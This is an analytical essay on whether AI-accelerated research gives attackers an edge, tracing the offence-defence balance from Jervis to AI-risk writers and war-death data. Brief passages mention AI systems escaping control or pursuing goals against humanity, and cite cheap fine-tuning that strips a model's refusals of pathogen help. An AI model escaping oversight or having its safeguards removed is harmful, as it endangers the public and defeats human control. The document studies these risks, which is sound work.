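# Does Advanced AI Favour Attackers? Offence, Defence and the Acceleration of Technology

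## The argument and where it comes from

Advanced artificial intelligence could speed up scientific and technical research in nearly every field at once. Most discussion of that prospect concerns its benefits, such as new medicines and cheaper energy, but some writers on AI risk consider it the technology's main danger. Research produces weapons as well as cures, and nobody knows in advance which fields could produce the worst weapons. If just one field produces a catastrophic weapon that defenders have no affordable way to stop, that weapon may be enough to devastate civilisation, however much good comes out of the other fields.

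Whether this is right depends largely on the offence–defence balance, or how much an attacker must spend to achieve a given aim compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it.

### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. AI will speed up research in most technology lines.
2. At least one line contains a technology that lets an attacker do catastrophic harm which defenders cannot prevent at a bearable cost.
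3. That technology will be usable before its defence is ready.
4. Someone able to use it will do so.
5. Whatever has kept the world stable so far will not hold.

The argument's conclusion is that advanced AI will destabilise the world. "Destabilise" here means to make war, mass-casualty attack or collapse markedly more likely, whether through conflict between great powers or the acts of small groups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses both AI developments that upset the balance of power and raise the odds of great-power war, and a spread of capable AI hackers and virologists that makes it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe.

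A technology line is a field of technical development that can advance on its own, such as virology, software exploitation (finding and using flaws in programs) or missile guidance. A general accelerator speeds up research in most fields at once. If premise 1 is true, AI is a general accelerator. The threshold for "catastrophe" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: at least 15% of the world's people dead, or world GDP reduced by more than half for over ten years. At today's population, 15% is about 1.2 billion people, so many terrible events fall below the threshold.

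Premise 2 is true if even one such technology exists, so it is easier to accept and harder to refute than a claim about virology or missiles in particular. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes a similar point about hostile AI, where an attacker's win in any one domain can break the whole defence if it is enough for a takeover.

Premise 3 matters where defenders could bring the cost of defence down over time, because the damage then depends on how long they take. It can look redundant because a technology that has no affordable defence will arrive before one.

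The argument needs all five premises to be true. A reader who gave each one a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together a chance of about 17%. That is still high enough to worry about, given the stakes, but serious doubt about any one premise would lower it substantially.

### Two claims that sound like it

People often confuse this argument with the claims that AI is itself a weapon or that AI will seek power for itself. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early overview from the large grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, includes both claims, saying that someone might weaponise the technology or create an extremely powerful AI agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests.

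AI can be used directly as a weapon, to steer a drone or break into a network. In the argument from acceleration, AI may play no part in the attack itself, having contributed years earlier to laboratory research, perhaps research that nobody intended for weapons. This distinction blurs in cybersecurity, where a program that finds software flaws is both a research tool and a weapon. The argument also does not require AI to be inherently offensive. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of pattern recognition, which can detect intruders in a computer system or help an attack avoid detection, depending on how people develop, deploy and control it.

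The argument also differs from the claim about power-seeking AI because it doesn't depend on AI systems pursuing their own goals. If every AI system did exactly what its user asked, fears about such systems would lapse, but the five premises would be unaffected. Katja Grace and Nathan Young separate the two arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, an August 2024 list from AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI. Their entry on "competent non-aligned agents" requires AI systems with bad goals and the competence to achieve them, while their entry on "catastrophic tools" requires neither. Grace and Young also warn against adding up the ten arguments as if they were separate risks, because they often share scenarios and evidence.

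### The claim from 2016 to 2026

The claim appears in two 2016 posts by Holden Karnofsky for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker later renamed Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes the danger. Karnofsky wrote that one of the main ways AI could be transformative was by enabling or accelerating "one or more enormously powerful technologies", which authoritarians or terrorists might then use for their own ends. He thought the possible damage was nearly limitless. He called this danger misuse risk and distinguished it from accident risk, in which AI systems pursue goals their designers did not intend.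 He also cautioned that misuse scenarios should not dominate thinking about AI any more than they should dominate thinking about other powerful technologies. His sketch contains premises 1 and 4 and very little about defence.

Seven years later, Amodei (2023) brought the claim to the United States Senate and gave it a timeframe. As chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, he submitted *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* to a Judiciary subcommittee for its hearing on 25 July 2023. He grouped the risks by how soon they might arrive. Bias and misinformation were already present, while loss of control over autonomous systems was the most distant risk. The medium-term risk, two to three years away, was AI that would yield extraordinary insights across many sciences but also "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". He named cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and,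 above all, biology as the fields of concern.

His evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that textbooks and search engines do not supply. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk they could fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers put safeguards in place. He understandably gave the senators only a coarse summary of the study, so outsiders could not check the extrapolation.

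That window closed in July 2026. Late in it, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, judged in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI did not so far appear to enable individuals or small groups to threaten the survival of society. They added that this might reflect only the current state of the technology. Their judgement counts against reading Amodei's testimony as a prediction of mass destruction by 2026, but it doesn't refute the testimony itself, which forecast only a risk, and only in the absence of safeguards.

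Generous and colleagues also describe the mechanism behind premise 3. They argue that defence planning has relied on countries building defences as fast as scientific advances create new options for their adversaries. They expect AI to speed up those advances so that the building of defences falls behind.

Grace, Young and Josh Hart put the claim into numbered steps in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024). Their three premises are that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if people developed them, that AI will markedly speed up the development of harmful technologies, and that AI will markedly widen access to them. They infer from these premises that AI development poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), a threat to humanity's survival or its long-run future.

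The inference has a gap, because none of the three premises mentions defence. AI Impacts raises this problem in the counterarguments it printed beside the argument, saying that if AI supplies more thinking of every kind, it should also speed up the work that reduces such risks. Premises 2 and 3 of the longer version are meant to answer this objection. One variant on the same page improves on the summary by specifying technologies that give small groups great destructive power without giving anybody else the means of defence. Another variant, about accidents, usefully corrects premise 4, because a sufficiently dangerous technology might cause harm without a malicious user. A third concerns the help that AI would give to projects that few people are willing to work on.

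AI Impacts also gives counterarguments to the remaining premises. Building a catastrophic technology does not make its use highly likely, and technologies dangerous enough to threaten extinction may stay out of reach for some time, even with fairly advanced AI.

### Nielsen: power, not disobedience

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has made the argument most fully, in two talks about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. In his April 2025 talk *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the danger lies in the power such systems confer, whether people or the machines wield it, and that whether the machines obey is secondary.

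Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature inevitably serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A system built to find out how the world works will therefore find dangerous truths close to the useful ones. Its makers can train it to withhold them, but the boundary of permissible knowledge is a matter of social agreement and a less clear target than understanding reality. Armies, companies and open-source developers will draw that boundary in different places. Removing the restrictions is also cheap. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Making systems obedient therefore does not keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

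He most fears a "recipe for ruin", his name for a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill most people. He admits that nobody yet knows of one. On premise 4, he cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, whose leaders had turned from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. The cult killed dozens of people with sarin, a nerve gas. On premise 5, his best example is the nuclear bomb. The weapon designer Ted Taylor hinted in print that a simple one was possible, and at least two people then produced plausible designs. The scarcity of fissile material is still a barrier, and AI that only supplied knowledge would not remove it.

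Nielsen treats an AI that escapes control as one special case of a recipe for ruin. He thinks the usual focus on this case does harm in two ways. It leads people who find rogue machines implausible to dismiss the whole danger, and it draws people who find them plausible into alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. In his view, that work makes the systems more attractive as products and so brings the dangerous capabilities closer.

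Obedience may matter more than this argument suggests. If developers trained an AI to refuse to develop any technology that institutions could not keep up with, it would offer real protection, provided that few others could build an equally capable one. Nielsen replies that others will build one unless a single organisation becomes totally dominant. The disagreement is about how fast and how widely the capability spreads. Nielsen's special case also does not quite fit the definition of a recipe for ruin, because machines that took control of ordinary robots and infrastructure across the world would be neither cheap nor easy to make.

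He raises the best objection himself, which is that societies have usually dealt with dangers as they arose, can screen orders for synthetic DNA and police the equipment, and will have ASI to help them. He answers that technology sometimes advances suddenly, and cites Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The anecdote shows that experts can fail to foresee a sudden advance, but it is weak evidence that institutions will generally fail to catch up.

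The second talk, *Which Future?* (Nielsen, February 2026), develops this point further. Nielsen argues that defence against a new threat often takes a coordinated response from a whole society, and that institutions move more slowly than technological discovery. He compares this to fire, which is far easier to start than to guard against. Societies changed building materials, wrote fire codes and installed alarms rather than relying mainly on safer matches, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen uses the example to show how expensive it is to secure the world outside the technology itself. It also shows that a rich society can live for a long time with a threat for which attack is far cheaper than defence.

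He calls his graphs of accelerating danger "heuristic intuition pumps, not rigorous models". He also asks how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that by 2026 bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources.

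The forum post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) goes further. It argues that even an AI that refused every request for help with a weapon would add to the danger, because it would advance biology in general and a malicious scientist could use the published results. If AI packs a hundred years of progress into ten, the post argues, the knowledge needed to make an extinction-level pathogen will arrive by about 2036. It concludes that the offence–defence balance is irrelevant, since the ability to make such a pathogen rises from zero whichever side the balance favours. But the balance still matters, because defences could stop someone who can make the pathogen from killing everyone with it. One commenter objected that the post assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the means of managing it, the same gap that Grace and her colleagues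 had noted two years before.

### What decides the matter

The terms "offence" and "defence" have since become common among people who work on these risks. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* notes that biosecurity specialists often call their field "offense-dominant", meaning that preventing an attack costs more than carrying one out. It also notes that Amodei has more recently written of an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology that new technology might reverse.

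How much of the argument holds depends on how offence-dominant the world already is and on what AI would change. If defence is easier than attack in every domain that matters, AI would have to reverse that in at least one of them before anything in the five premises could happen. If attack is already easier in some domains, something other than easy defence has prevented catastrophe there, such as the scarcity of fissile material or the small number of people who have both the skill and the wish to kill on a large scale. The argument then depends on whether AI would erode that constraint.

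## What it means to call a technology offence-dominant

The term "offence-dominant" comes from the study of war between states, and people argued about its meaning for decades before anyone applied it to AI. That argument still matters because people who call biotechnology or AI offence-dominant often mean different quantities.

### From Jervis to a ratio of costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its modern form in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The security dilemma is that a state's efforts to make itself safer can make its neighbours less safe. He argued that the dilemma is mild when defence has the advantage and severe when offence does. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) ranked the article among the most influential on international relations of the previous 25 years.

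Robert Jervis defined offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divided this into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow.

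The defender in this sense is whoever holds the ground, so a technology that favours defence can protect what an aggressor has already taken. In 1914 Germany overran part of northern France, and trenches and machine guns then made it very hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out.

The offence-defence balance depends on geography as well as technology, and Jervis gave the two equal weight. His railway examples show that whether railways favoured attack depended on where the tracks ended and how wide they were. Late nineteenth-century diplomats worried a great deal about new lines because a railway to a border could carry an invading army. Russia built its tracks to a broader gauge than its neighbours did, which complicated logistics for any attacker in the region, including Russia.

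Jack Levy, another political scientist, argued in 1984 that the term "offence-defence balance" was too vague and too broad to be useful in theory. He found that writers had defined the balance by the ease of conquering territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis that is plausible under one of these definitions can be false or empty under another. For example, "offence-dominance makes war more likely" is a real claim if offence-dominance means that attackers need relatively few resources to overcome defenders, but it is close to a tautology if offence-dominance means that states find it attractive to attack.

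The best reply is to pick one meaning and keep to it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has deployed forces costing $100 billion and the attacker would need $300 billion to get through them, the ratio is 3:1 and defence has the advantage. A ratio below one favours offence. This definition separates the balance from the incentive to strike first. It also avoids the circularity, because an analyst can estimate both costs before anybody attacks.

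Critics have a better case when they say the balance is hard to measure, though Glaser and Kaufmann argue that they exaggerate the difficulty. European leaders before 1914 expected quick and decisive offensives, but the war brought four years of trench warfare. The French and British then expected defence to dominate the next war too, until German armour broke through in 1940. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given the advantage back to defenders, since a $20,000 missile could destroy a tank costing half a million dollars. Further study cast doubt on this conclusion, and by 1978 Jervis thought no firm judgement was possible.

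In the missile example, the offence–defence balance depends on how many missiles, with their crews and positions, a defender needs along the whole border to stop the tanks that actually attack. It is a common error to judge the balance by comparing the price of one missile with the price of one tank.

The dispute continued in *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998), an exchange of letters in which James Davis, Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard challenged this line of work and Glaser and Kaufmann replied. Levy's complaint about meaning has an answer, and the balance is still a quantity even though experts often misjudge it. But the difficulty of measuring it is a reason to distrust confident statements about it, especially for technologies that nobody has built yet.

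### Four measures that people mix up

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is about taking territory, so it is not much use for thinking about an attacker who wants no land, such as someone who releases a pathogen or shuts down a power grid. For catastrophic risks, it is reasonable to replace "take territory" with "do a given amount of damage", but this produces a different measure. A technology can favour defence on one measure and offence on the other.

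Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. The table gives the answers for two states with a second-strike capability, meaning each could retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked first.

| Measure | What it compares or counts | Result for nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of taking territory | The cost of conquering land against the cost of holding it | Favours defence, because an invader risks its own destruction |
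| Cost of doing damage | The cost of destroying a city against the cost of protecting it | Strongly favours offence |
| Advantage of striking first | The position of a state that strikes first against that of one that waits | Small if both sides' weapons are well protected |
| Frequency of attack | How often anyone uses the weapon | No use in war since 1945 |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the second measure to assess the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American Cold War programme to intercept incoming missiles. The programme could not produce an impermeable shield despite heavy investment, and they conclude that offence remained dominant. Jervis came close to the opposite conclusion about the same weapons. He too thought defence was impossible, but he also thought attack made no sense, because the victim would destroy the attacker in return. For a state that only wanted to be safe, he argued,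 this was equivalent to an advantage for defence. Safety was also cheap, since in the 1970s the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and either superpower could protect its ability to retaliate for much less than its rival would have to spend trying to destroy that ability.

Both judgements are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the cost of stopping a missile, while Jervis described the cost of being safe from a rival that can be deterred. Which one matters for a new weapon depends on who might use it. Jervis's reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who doesn't mind dying or can't be identified.

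The advantage of striking first can depend on how a weapon is deployed. A state with missiles on unprotected sites is under pressure in a crisis to fire them before the enemy destroys them. If the same missiles are in hardened silos, the state can wait.

The frequency of attacks is the least reliable of the four as a guide to cost. It depends on the cost of attack and defence, but also on how many people want to attack and what they expect to happen to them afterwards. Decades without an attack could mean that defence is cheap, or that defence is hopeless but nobody has tried to attack.

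None of these measures shows whether defenders can afford to pay. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and preventing it costs $1 billion. The ratio is 1:1,000, an enormous advantage for offence, yet a rich country could pay for the defence without much trouble. Now suppose an attack costs $100 billion and preventing it costs $50 billion. Defence has a 2:1 advantage, but most governments still could not afford it. Premise 2 of the argument from acceleration depends on whether defenders can afford the cost, so anyone arguing for it has to estimate the total cost of defence as well as the ratio.

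### Why a balance belongs to a pair of opponents

A cost ratio depends on the attacker, the defender and the aim. The 2026 essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, from the blog The Course Correct, illustrates this with three invented countries. Countryland is flat, Nationplace is mountainous and Stateground has long coasts.

Suppose Countryland is considering three attacks, all with the same army and technology. Seizing half of Nationplace would require Countryland to spend three times as much as Nationplace spends on defence, a ratio of 3:1, because of the mountains. For seizing all of Nationplace, the ratio falls to 1:1, because Nationplace's small population is too thinly spread to defend everything. For attacking Stateground, which is exposed, the ratio is 1:2.

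The numbers are invented, and larger aims need not favour the attacker as they do here. Jervis thought conquest usually gets harder the deeper an army pushes, because its supply lines lengthen and nationalism makes the defenders fight harder. But in real cases too, the same force can be strong enough for one task and too weak for another. At the Washington Naval Conference in 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. The Japanese fleet was too small to beat the Americans far from home, but it could hope to hold them off close to home, because they would arrive after crossing an ocean without protected bases.

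The essay then reverses the roles. Countryland is geographically exposed, and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so Nationplace could seize half of Countryland for one-sixth of what Countryland would need to spend to stop it. That ratio is 1:6. The two countries therefore have two balances between them, 3:1 when Countryland attacks and 1:6 when Nationplace attacks. Multiplying them gives what the essay, following Glaser and Kaufmann, calls the compound balance:

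3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below one means that the relationship as a whole favours offence. To see why, consider what each country's money does to the other:

- If Countryland spends $6 on attack, Nationplace has to spend $2 on defence to cancel it. If Countryland spends the $6 on defence, it cancels only $1 of Nationplace's attack.
- If Nationplace spends $1 on attack, Countryland has to spend $6 on defence to cancel it. If Nationplace spends the $1 on defence, it cancels $3 of Countryland's attack.

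For both countries, a dollar spent on attack is worth twice as much against the rival as a dollar spent on defence. Countryland is at a disadvantage in both roles, but less so when it attacks, while Nationplace's advantage in both roles is larger when it attacks. The essay concludes that both would prefer offence.

This conclusion holds for rivals who care about the burden they impose on each other, but it does not follow for a country that only wants to be safe as cheaply as possible. Suppose that attacking would cost Countryland $150 billion and Nationplace could prevent the attack for $50 billion, while attacking would cost Nationplace $100 billion and Countryland could prevent the attack for $600 billion. The ratios are still 3:1 and 1:6. Countryland would save money by attacking, but Nationplace would save money by defending. A compound balance below one guarantees only that attack is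 cheaper than defence for at least one country. The essay leaves who would strike first to game theory and context.

To raise the compound balance above one, Countryland has to cut its cost of defence from $6 to below $3 for each dollar Nationplace spends on attack. Defence can therefore still cost more than attack when the balance passes one. In the essay, Countryland builds walls that cut the cost to $1, and the compound balance becomes 3:1.

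The compound balance matters when either side might attack, as with two rival states. When the threat is a lone bioterrorist, society is always the defender, so only one ratio matters. The argument from acceleration covers both kinds of danger, so a single figure for a technology's balance would be misleading even if someone could calculate it.

Averaging over many pairs of opponents does not solve this. In the essay, Stateground has a stock of biological weapons that it does not use because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's walls remove that fear, and the compound balance between those two countries becomes 1:50. The essay suggests taking the geometric mean of 1:50 and 3:1, which is about 1:4, but leaves open how best to combine balances. The mean is a poor choice for catastrophic risks, because when one successful attack is enough to devastate everyone,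 the worst pair matters far more than the average. If Countryland improved its position against Nationplace from 3:1 to 50:1, the average would rise to 1:1, even though Stateground's pathogen would be as dangerous as before.

### Whether AI can have an inherent lean

Hendrycks and colleagues claim in a heading that AI is often offence-dominant, which is an odd thing to say about such a general technology if a balance belongs to a particular contest. They give two main reasons. First, cures for an engineered pathogen take longer to develop than the pathogen does, and the pathogen multiplies in the meantime. Second, the computers that run critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems often go unpatched for years or even decades, because some cannot stop running for an update, some use software whose maker has gone out of business, and some have to stay compatible with old equipment.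 An attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, and AI tools could help even a novice find it.

These grounds are mostly facts about viruses and old control systems that would be true even without AI. In this argument, AI would let more people take advantage of them. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, which can be more resilient. An AI system would be equally good at finding flaws in Chrome and in a water plant's software, but the results could differ because Chrome's developers can send out a repair quickly and the water plant's operators often can't.

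In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Giulio Corsi, Kyle Kilian and Richard Mallah argue that AI does not inherently favour attackers or defenders, and that the same system can favour attackers in one application and defenders in another. They group the influences on the outcome into six categories: the system's raw capability, who has access to it, how easily users can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards surround it, and the social and technical context. People can at least partly control most of these. For example, a developer who lets anyone download and modify a model makes it more useful both to people building defences and to people planning attacks.

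They also treat society as a whole, rather than a pair of states, as the party that AI harms or protects. This suits the case of the lone bioterrorist. It works less well for rival states, because a system that makes one safer may make the other less safe, and somebody then has to decide how to combine the two effects.

Their position is less firmly neutral than it first appears. A page after denying that the lean is intrinsic, they write that offensive applications can often have "intrinsic advantages", because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Their example is deepfake disinformation, which people can produce with fairly accessible tools and which is hard to counteract. The two statements are compatible if the advantage comes from the task, since an attacker has to find only one gap while a defender has to cover them all, whatever tools they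 use.

Even that advantage depends on whether defenders can close a gap permanently or only watch it. If they can close it, better tools for finding gaps may help them more than attackers, because the gaps eventually run out. If they can only watch, better tools may help attackers more, because each discovery forces defenders to divide their attention among more gaps.

The two papers disagree less about AI than their wording suggests. Neither gives evidence that AI favours the same side in every contest, and both describe tasks that are easier for attackers. They mainly disagree about how much of that advantage people can remove. No policy will stop viruses from multiplying, but policy could shorten delays in patching software, which depend partly on what operators are willing to pay for and how much downtime they will accept.

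No evidence could settle whether "AI is offence-dominant" is true, because the sentence does not specify which contests it covers. "AI favours the attacker in every contest" has a definite meaning, but neither paper endorses it. "AI favours the attacker in most contests" would need a list of contests and a way to weight them, since a thousand kinds of petty fraud should not outweigh one kind of pandemic.

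Evidence can settle a claim that a technology is offence-dominant only if the claim names the attacker, the defender and the attacker's aim, and specifies who has which AI systems and when. For example, someone might claim that once a small group and a government both have AI systems of a certain ability, it will cost the group less to kill a million people with a pathogen than it will cost the government to prevent it. This claim is either true or false, even if nobody can yet measure the two costs well.

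Calling a technology offence-dominant is also different from saying that AI will shift the balance towards the attacker. If AI moved the ratio of attacker's to defender's costs from 1:6 to 1:4, it would help the defender, but the contest would still be offence-dominant. A move from 10:1 to 5:1 would help the attacker and still leave defence with a clear advantage. Much of the evidence that Hendrycks and colleagues give concerns the existing balance in biology and infrastructure. Showing that AI shifts that balance further towards attackers requires separate evidence about how AI changes each side's costs.

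Premise 2 is about where the balance stands in the worst contest, so it could be true even if AI had moved that balance towards defence.

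## Whether today's world already favours attackers

Nuclear weapons arguably make premises 2 and 3 true already. A large enough nuclear war could kill more than 15% of the world's people, and no country can stop the missiles at a bearable cost. Only premise 4 has not come true, because nobody has started such a war.

Part of the argument from acceleration may therefore apply to today's world. A world is mildly offence-dominant if attacking takes fewer resources than defending in some important domains but catastrophe stays rare because few people attack.

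### Where attack is already cheaper

Most adults could kill a stranger with a kitchen knife and a moment's surprise. Full protection would require a bodyguard for every person, which no society could afford. This imbalance is old. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* suggests that castles may have given defence the advantage between feudal lords in the Middle Ages, even though people in towns could still stab each other by surprise.

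Cities have no good protection against a large nuclear attack. Even if a defender could shoot down 90% of 500 incoming warheads, far better than anyone has managed, 50 would still arrive.

Destroying things is also usually cheaper than building them. A bridge or a power grid works only while many parts are in the right place, and an attacker can choose which part to break. Ben Stewart gives the example of improvised explosives, which he calls an "asymmetric weapon", meaning a cheap way to do costly damage or force the other side into costly defence. He was commenting on Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), a blog post that disputes most predictions of a large shift towards attackers.

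These examples are enough to satisfy the "some important domains" part of the definition, but they don't show that attack takes fewer resources than defence everywhere. Breaking modern encryption takes vastly more computing power than using it, and an army that attacks prepared positions usually suffers heavy losses.

### What holds attackers back

Several restraints keep people from making attacks that they could make. They work on different people, and each has its own gaps.

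| Restraint | How it works | Whom it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Police catch and imprison the attacker | People who expect to die or to escape detection |
| Deterrence | The victim or its allies retaliate | Attackers with no territory, or whom nobody can identify |
| Scarce materials and skills | The attack needs something hard to get, such as fissile material | States, and anyone who finds a way round the shortage |
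| Lack of motive | Hardly anyone wants to kill on a large scale | The few who do |
| Living in the world afterwards | The attack would ruin the attacker's own surroundings | People who want to die, or who expect protection from the effects |

Punishment and lack of motive together keep murder rare. Every society has both, so their effects are hard to separate, but most people would presumably not kill a stranger even if they were sure they would go unpunished.

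The scarcity of fissile material prevents almost everyone from building nuclear weapons, and deterrence restrains the few states that have them. Some other weapons may not exist because they have no practical use for anyone who has to live in the world afterwards. In another comment on Tabarrok's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern points to nuclear designs that states considered but never built, including bombs of enormous yield and bombs meant to leave lasting radioactivity. Gwern sees no serious scientific doubt that such weapons are feasible.

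Most of the usual restraints on attackers did not apply to Aum Shinrikyo. The cult's leaders wanted an apocalypse, prison did not deter them, and they had no country for anyone to retaliate against. They killed dozens of people rather than thousands largely because they were bad at making and spreading their weapons. Bostrom calls people like these the "apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The scarcity of materials and skills is almost the only thing that restrains them.

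### Tabarrok's case for stability

Tabarrok thinks that most forecasts of a shift towards attackers rest on intuition. His main evidence against them is a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. In the economist Max Roser's version of the graph, reported in Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked*, the rate peaks at about 150 deaths per 100,000 people in the Thirty Years' War, 90 in the First World War and 200 in the Second.

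Tabarrok argues that no technology has moved the rate far outside the range it covered between 1400 and 1650. Anyone who expects AI to do so therefore has the burden of proof.

Tabarrok says much the same about computer security. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, so a lone criminal now carries more computing power than IBM had ever produced by the 1970s. Yet viruses and ransomware do not endanger a large part of the online economy, and no country has gained a decisive advantage, though a forecaster in the 1970s might have expected a disaster for defenders. American military spending on cybersecurity rose by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers in line with growth in the economy and in its online share.

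His third case is biology, where the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen roughly a millionfold with no noticeable change in biological attacks. This case is the weakest of the three because sequencing only reads DNA, and an attacker would have to make a pathogen and spread it.

Tabarrok's explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that every attacker is in practice also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers need good security of their own. If each side needs both attack and defence, a technology that makes attack easier may not change the balance of power much.

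This fits rival states well. But as Wei Dai pointed out in the comments, it does not fit someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen, because that person has nothing to defend. David Manheim added that if Tabarrok is right about why the past was stable, people should worry more about bioweapons, where the explanation fails. Manheim is right, because Tabarrok's explanation depends on attackers having something to lose, as do most of the restraints in the table.

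### Whether war deaths measure the balance

Two months later, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in war do not measure the offence–defence balance, which is specific to a particular pair of opponents. In theory, deaths could rise or fall as attack becomes easier. Easy conquest should mean more wars, but strong defences should mean longer ones, which can kill more people. In the First World War, defence was very strong and the death rate from war reached one of its highest peaks.

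The war in Ukraine illustrates the same problem. WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally* (2026) reported figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group, showing that about 77,700 people died on the Russian side in 2025 and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side. Russia, the invader, lost more than five times as many people as Ukraine. It is hard to read this as a sign that attack was easy, although a ratio of deaths is not a ratio of costs. On Tabarrok's graph, these deaths would look the same as deaths from a successful conquest.

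O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled less than 1%. This measure has problems too, since better roads and administration also let states grow, and the number of independent states has risen greatly since 1945.

Tabarrok's best reply is that deaths are what people fear. If the balance has shifted many times and the death rate has stayed within its old range, then shifts in the balance matter less than forecasters suppose. Stewart thinks Tabarrok's evidence does not show that the balance is stable, but he accepts that it supports this weaker claim about how often and how intensely states fight.

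But the reply does not address a further objection from O'Keefe. A long-run average does not help a society that a stronger neighbour wiped out during a temporary advantage. Many societies were destroyed this way and did not recover when the balance shifted back. The argument from acceleration likewise requires only one sufficiently severe period of offence-dominance.

O'Keefe also thought that the worst wars were becoming deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, and several have since. Vasco Grilo replied in a comment that the highest rate in each century rose three times and fell twice, which is not a clear trend when a few enormous wars dominate the figures. In May 2024, O'Keefe wrote that Grilo had moved him significantly away from this view.

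The data are too weak for a fine judgement either way. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* explains that they come from a catalogue by the political scientist Peter Brecke, who called it unfinished and thought it could easily grow by 20% or more. Where Brecke found no death toll for a war, Our World in Data enters 32 deaths, the minimum for inclusion. The gaps are worst for the distant past and for wars outside Europe, so a complete record would probably make the early centuries look deadlier. That would weaken the evidence for a rising trend and, if anything, support Tabarrok.

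Recent figures are high for the period since the Cold War but low compared with the graph's peaks. UCDP counted about 244,600 people killed in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024 and the most since 1994. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives more than 255,000, also from UCDP data. Eight of the 65 active conflicts in 2025 were between states, twice as many as the year before and the most since the series began in 1946.

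The lower of the two totals comes to about 3 deaths per 100,000 people. The comparison with earlier centuries is rough because Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts by region* describes the UCDP figures as deaths due to fighting, while Brecke also tried to include deaths from disease and starvation.

Terrorism kills far fewer people than war. Counts depend on how terrorism is defined, but in recent years it has killed thousands of people a year worldwide, and the deadliest attack, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000. The line between terrorism and war is blurred where armed groups massacre civilians. The total for 2025 in Uppsala University's announcement, *UCDP* (Gunnarsson, 2026), includes about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence, which covers attacks on civilians by governments as well as by rebels.

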